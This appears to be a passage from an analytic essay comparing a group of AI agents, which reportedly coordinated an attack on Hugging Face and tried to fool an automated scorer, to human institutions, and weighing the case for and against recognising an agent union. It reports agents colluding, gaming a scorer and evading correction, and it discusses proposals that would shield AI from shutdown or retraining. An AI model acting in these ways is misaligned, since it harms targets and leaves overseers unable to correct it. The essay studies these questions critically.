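The agents were better at writing rules than at enforcing them. Some showed they felt answerable to the others. When early attempts to observe the scorer set off false alarms, the agents responsible apologised to the board and explained the mistake. But Ostrom's farmers had a reason not to cheat their neighbours, because they expected to go on living beside them. An agent near the end of its run doesn't have that reason. A few days of mostly voluntary compliance can't show whether the rules would have held if an agent had been determined to break them.

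The agents also overused the shared server in early July. Unlike in the small experiment with a token pool, they would all have benefited if each had used it less.

AI agents have also drafted rules for a commons of their own. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) examines clauses written by agents. One requires all agents to contribute "a baseline voluntary share" of idle computing power, set at 2%. Compliance would be easy to monitor because software can measure idle computing power. But a share that every agent must contribute isn't voluntary, and the computing power normally belongs to the agent's owner, who might not want to share it.

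Ostrom's principles help a group protect a resource for its users, but they don't ensure that the group treats outsiders well. If the July agents had had clear membership and working penalties, they might have attacked Hugging Face more efficiently. An overseer who has authorised a group of agents could use the principles to find out what the group lacks. If an unauthorised group met the principles, that would be a warning sign that it might last.

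### Leaders nobody elected

Jo Freeman, an American feminist (no relation to the economist discussed above), described another weakness of informal groups in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, first given as a talk in 1970. Many women's groups at the time refused to have leaders or formal rules. Freeman argued that they had leaders anyway, usually friends who talked outside meetings and knew more than everyone else. The members had not elected these leaders, so they could not vote them out.

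The founder's successor on the July board fits the first half of this account. It began to assign work without asking anyone, and the board had no procedure for dismissing it. But its share of assignments soon shrank, so it didn't become entrenched. One likely reason is that every agent could read the main list, whereas the informal leaders Freeman described kept their position partly by having information that others lacked.

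Ada, the leader of the Minecraft colony, is closer to Freeman's description. So many agents wrote to it privately that it probably knew more about the colony than any of them did.

Freeman also noticed that when a group has no official spokesperson, the press picks one. Something similar happened after July, when Axios called the successor a "new boss". Freeman recommended that groups vote to give people specific tasks and powers, hold them accountable to the group, rotate the posts and share information widely. In an authorised team of agents, some of these measures would also help the people in charge, who would know which powers each agent had and could remove an agent.

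### Tribe, Big Man or firm

Since July, writers have compared what the agents built to several other kinds of human group. The events of 12 July, when the main coordinators of the attack disappeared together, are a useful test of these comparisons. A firm would have filled the coordinators' posts. In a group held together by personal influence, followers would have moved to whoever could lead them next. In a tribe, the customs would have outlasted the leaders.

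Morris (2026) argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that the agents formed a tribe rather than a swarm. In a swarm, such as a flock of birds, each member reacts to its neighbours without a shared script. Morris attributes human tribes to three instincts. People copy their peers, which creates norms. They emulate prestigious people, which creates ideals and a willingness to make sacrifices. They also preserve the ways of the past, which creates institutions.

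The July board offers some evidence for all three. An agent copied another's inbox, and hundreds of agents changed projects after a breakthrough by 38148C, which another agent had called "BRILLIANT". Agents were still using HOLD after the coordinators had gone. Social Europe is too quick to say that the agents had no sense of history. When one agent found the board, it decided it needed to understand the history of the agents' collaboration there, and another looked for a precedent before replacing a missing file.

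Morris takes the comparison too far in other places. He thinks the agents altered their records to manage impressions, as human communities do, but the transcripts show them trying to fool an automated scorer and rarely reasoning about how to hide anything from people. He also writes that the agents went through the same steps as human cultures, only much faster. Those steps are hard to separate, because the agents were already using HOLD, which he counts among the early norms, on the same day that some of them risked their runs for the group. The July board also differed from a tribe, which has outsiders, because it accepted any agent that turned up.

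The "Big Man" comparison explains the leadership better. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins used the term in 1963 for leaders in Melanesia who held no office and gained followers through generosity, persuasion and skill. A Big Man couldn't simply pass on his position, and his followers could leave him for a rival. *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA* (Policy Tensor, 2026) applies the term to the July board. It suggests that a hierarchy could arise among virtually identical agents because work that some had already done shaped what later ones could do.

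The successor fits this pattern quite well. It promised credit to those who helped, and it led only as long as others took up its projects. After 12 July, the remaining agents followed a new coordinator. Policy Tensor describes the successor as leading the whole swarm, which would make it more like a chief.

How identical agents became unequal is also less puzzling than Policy Tensor suggests. The successor had a much larger budget than the founder, which gave it the kind of advantage a Big Man has when he has more pigs to give away. Policy Tensor is right that the agents, unlike social insects, went through no selection process during the five days on the board, but training is a selection process of a kind, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels.

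A firm is the human group that least resembles the July agents, since no coordinator could hire, pay or dismiss anyone. The comparison fits better for teams in which people assign the roles, such as Anthropic's shop with its CEO agent. An opinion piece on Common Dreams accepts that the July agents organised like a human collective but treats the company that ran them as the greater concern. In effect, it applies the incentive explanation of the agents' behaviour to people, arguing that employees, investors and politicians don't need to conspire because they all stand to gain if AI keeps advancing.

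### The case for recognising a union of agents

The most direct argument for recognition is that agents may have interests of their own. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will have such interests in the near future. Even if they are right, a union isn't the obvious remedy, since people protect animals' interests through laws and inspectors.

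An agent's request for a union adds little support to the comparison with labour unions. Another clause in *Can AI agents make law?* gives agents the right to form "associations and collective bargaining units". In the study's comparison, this clause was close to both bodies of human law, as one would expect if the agents had borrowed the idea.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes a different argument, which doesn't depend on whether agents have welfare. It considers future AI systems that can pursue long-term plans and whose goals conflict with people's. It argues that the two sides would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would do best to disable the other permanently even though both would be better off at peace. The payoffs below are illustrative, with people's listed first.

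| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

People score one point more by attacking, whatever the AI does, and the AI scores one point more by attacking, whatever people do. Both therefore attack, and each gets 1 point instead of the 3 it would get from peace. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that the two sides could trade. Suppose that trade adds 2 points for each side as long as both keep the peace. Each side then gets 5 points from peace, while a surprise attack still gets the attacker only 4. A side that expects peace should now keep it, though a side that expects an attack should still attack first. Trade makes peace stable in this example, but the two sides still have to trust each other enough to begin.

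Salib and Goldstein's argument is a good one for contracts but a weaker one for unions. It relies on many small transactions over a long period, so that no single dispute is worth a war. A union would combine many agents into one bloc and many small disputes into a few large ones. The argument also requires AI systems that last long enough to benefit from the proceeds and that need something people can provide. Agents like those in July, whose runs ended within days, had little use for property.

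A union could also be merely a fixed procedure for contesting decisions. Agents would report on one another's working conditions and file complaints that the operator had to answer. Each agent would give its own assessment before the operator changed the basic rules, but the operator would keep the final say. The reason for this is that an operator who controls the tasks, the grading and the shutdowns makes mistakes that nobody else can correct.

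OpenAI could have used such a procedure in July, when a few hundred complaints about impossible tasks would have been hard to miss. Staff would still have to check the complaints, because copies of the same model may all make the same mistake, and an agent that wants an easier task has a reason to call its own impossible. A reporting system could do all this without being called a union.

### The case against

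The strongest objection to recognition is that it could give the most protection to the groups of agents that most need correcting. Under labour law, an employer may not dismiss workers because they have organised. If agents had the same protection, a developer could not shut them down or retrain them because they had begun to coordinate, which is what OpenAI needed to do in July.

Some proposals go further. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that a superintelligent AI's main reason to take over is that people can turn it off. It therefore proposes a contract that would give such a system inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and of the computing power it needs. It predicts that AI systems would keep to the contract, partly because the contract would protect them from one another. But a developer that gave up control of the weights could no longer correct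 a system that turned out to be dangerous. The July attack also did not begin with a fear of being turned off, and the investigators did not find that fear among the reasons for joining.

Recognition might also leave nobody to hold responsible. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced plans for a "non-human corporation", which AI agents could own and run without any human shareholders. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) recounts his dispute over this with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who objected that the threat of prison means nothing to a machine. Milei replied that legal status would make agents easier to govern, because the authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them. His reply doesn't help the case for a union, because he defends legal status as a way for the state to control agents, whereas the protections of labour law would give agents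 some power against those who run them.

Human unions may also object to AI agents unionising. A company that could create thousands of agents and have them join a union might use them to speak for "the workforce" against its staff. Some human unions already bargain for limits on AI, and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* mentions agreements at newspapers that require human oversight of AI-assisted journalism.

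*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers the worry about correction by arguing that people's rights conflict all the time, and that courts resolve these conflicts by balancing the rights and following due process. It also argues that switching off a dangerous AI would be at least as safe and feasible under a system of rights as it is now.

That depends on when the hearing takes place. On the morning of 11 July, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, so a hearing before the shutdown would have come too late. Afterwards there would be more time, because a developer can pause an agent, save its state and restart it if the shutdown turns out to have been a mistake. People detained before trial, by contrast, can't get the time back. Retraining changes the model itself, so a developer would also have to store the earlier version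 to keep the decision reversible, as OpenAI has done with the research model from July.
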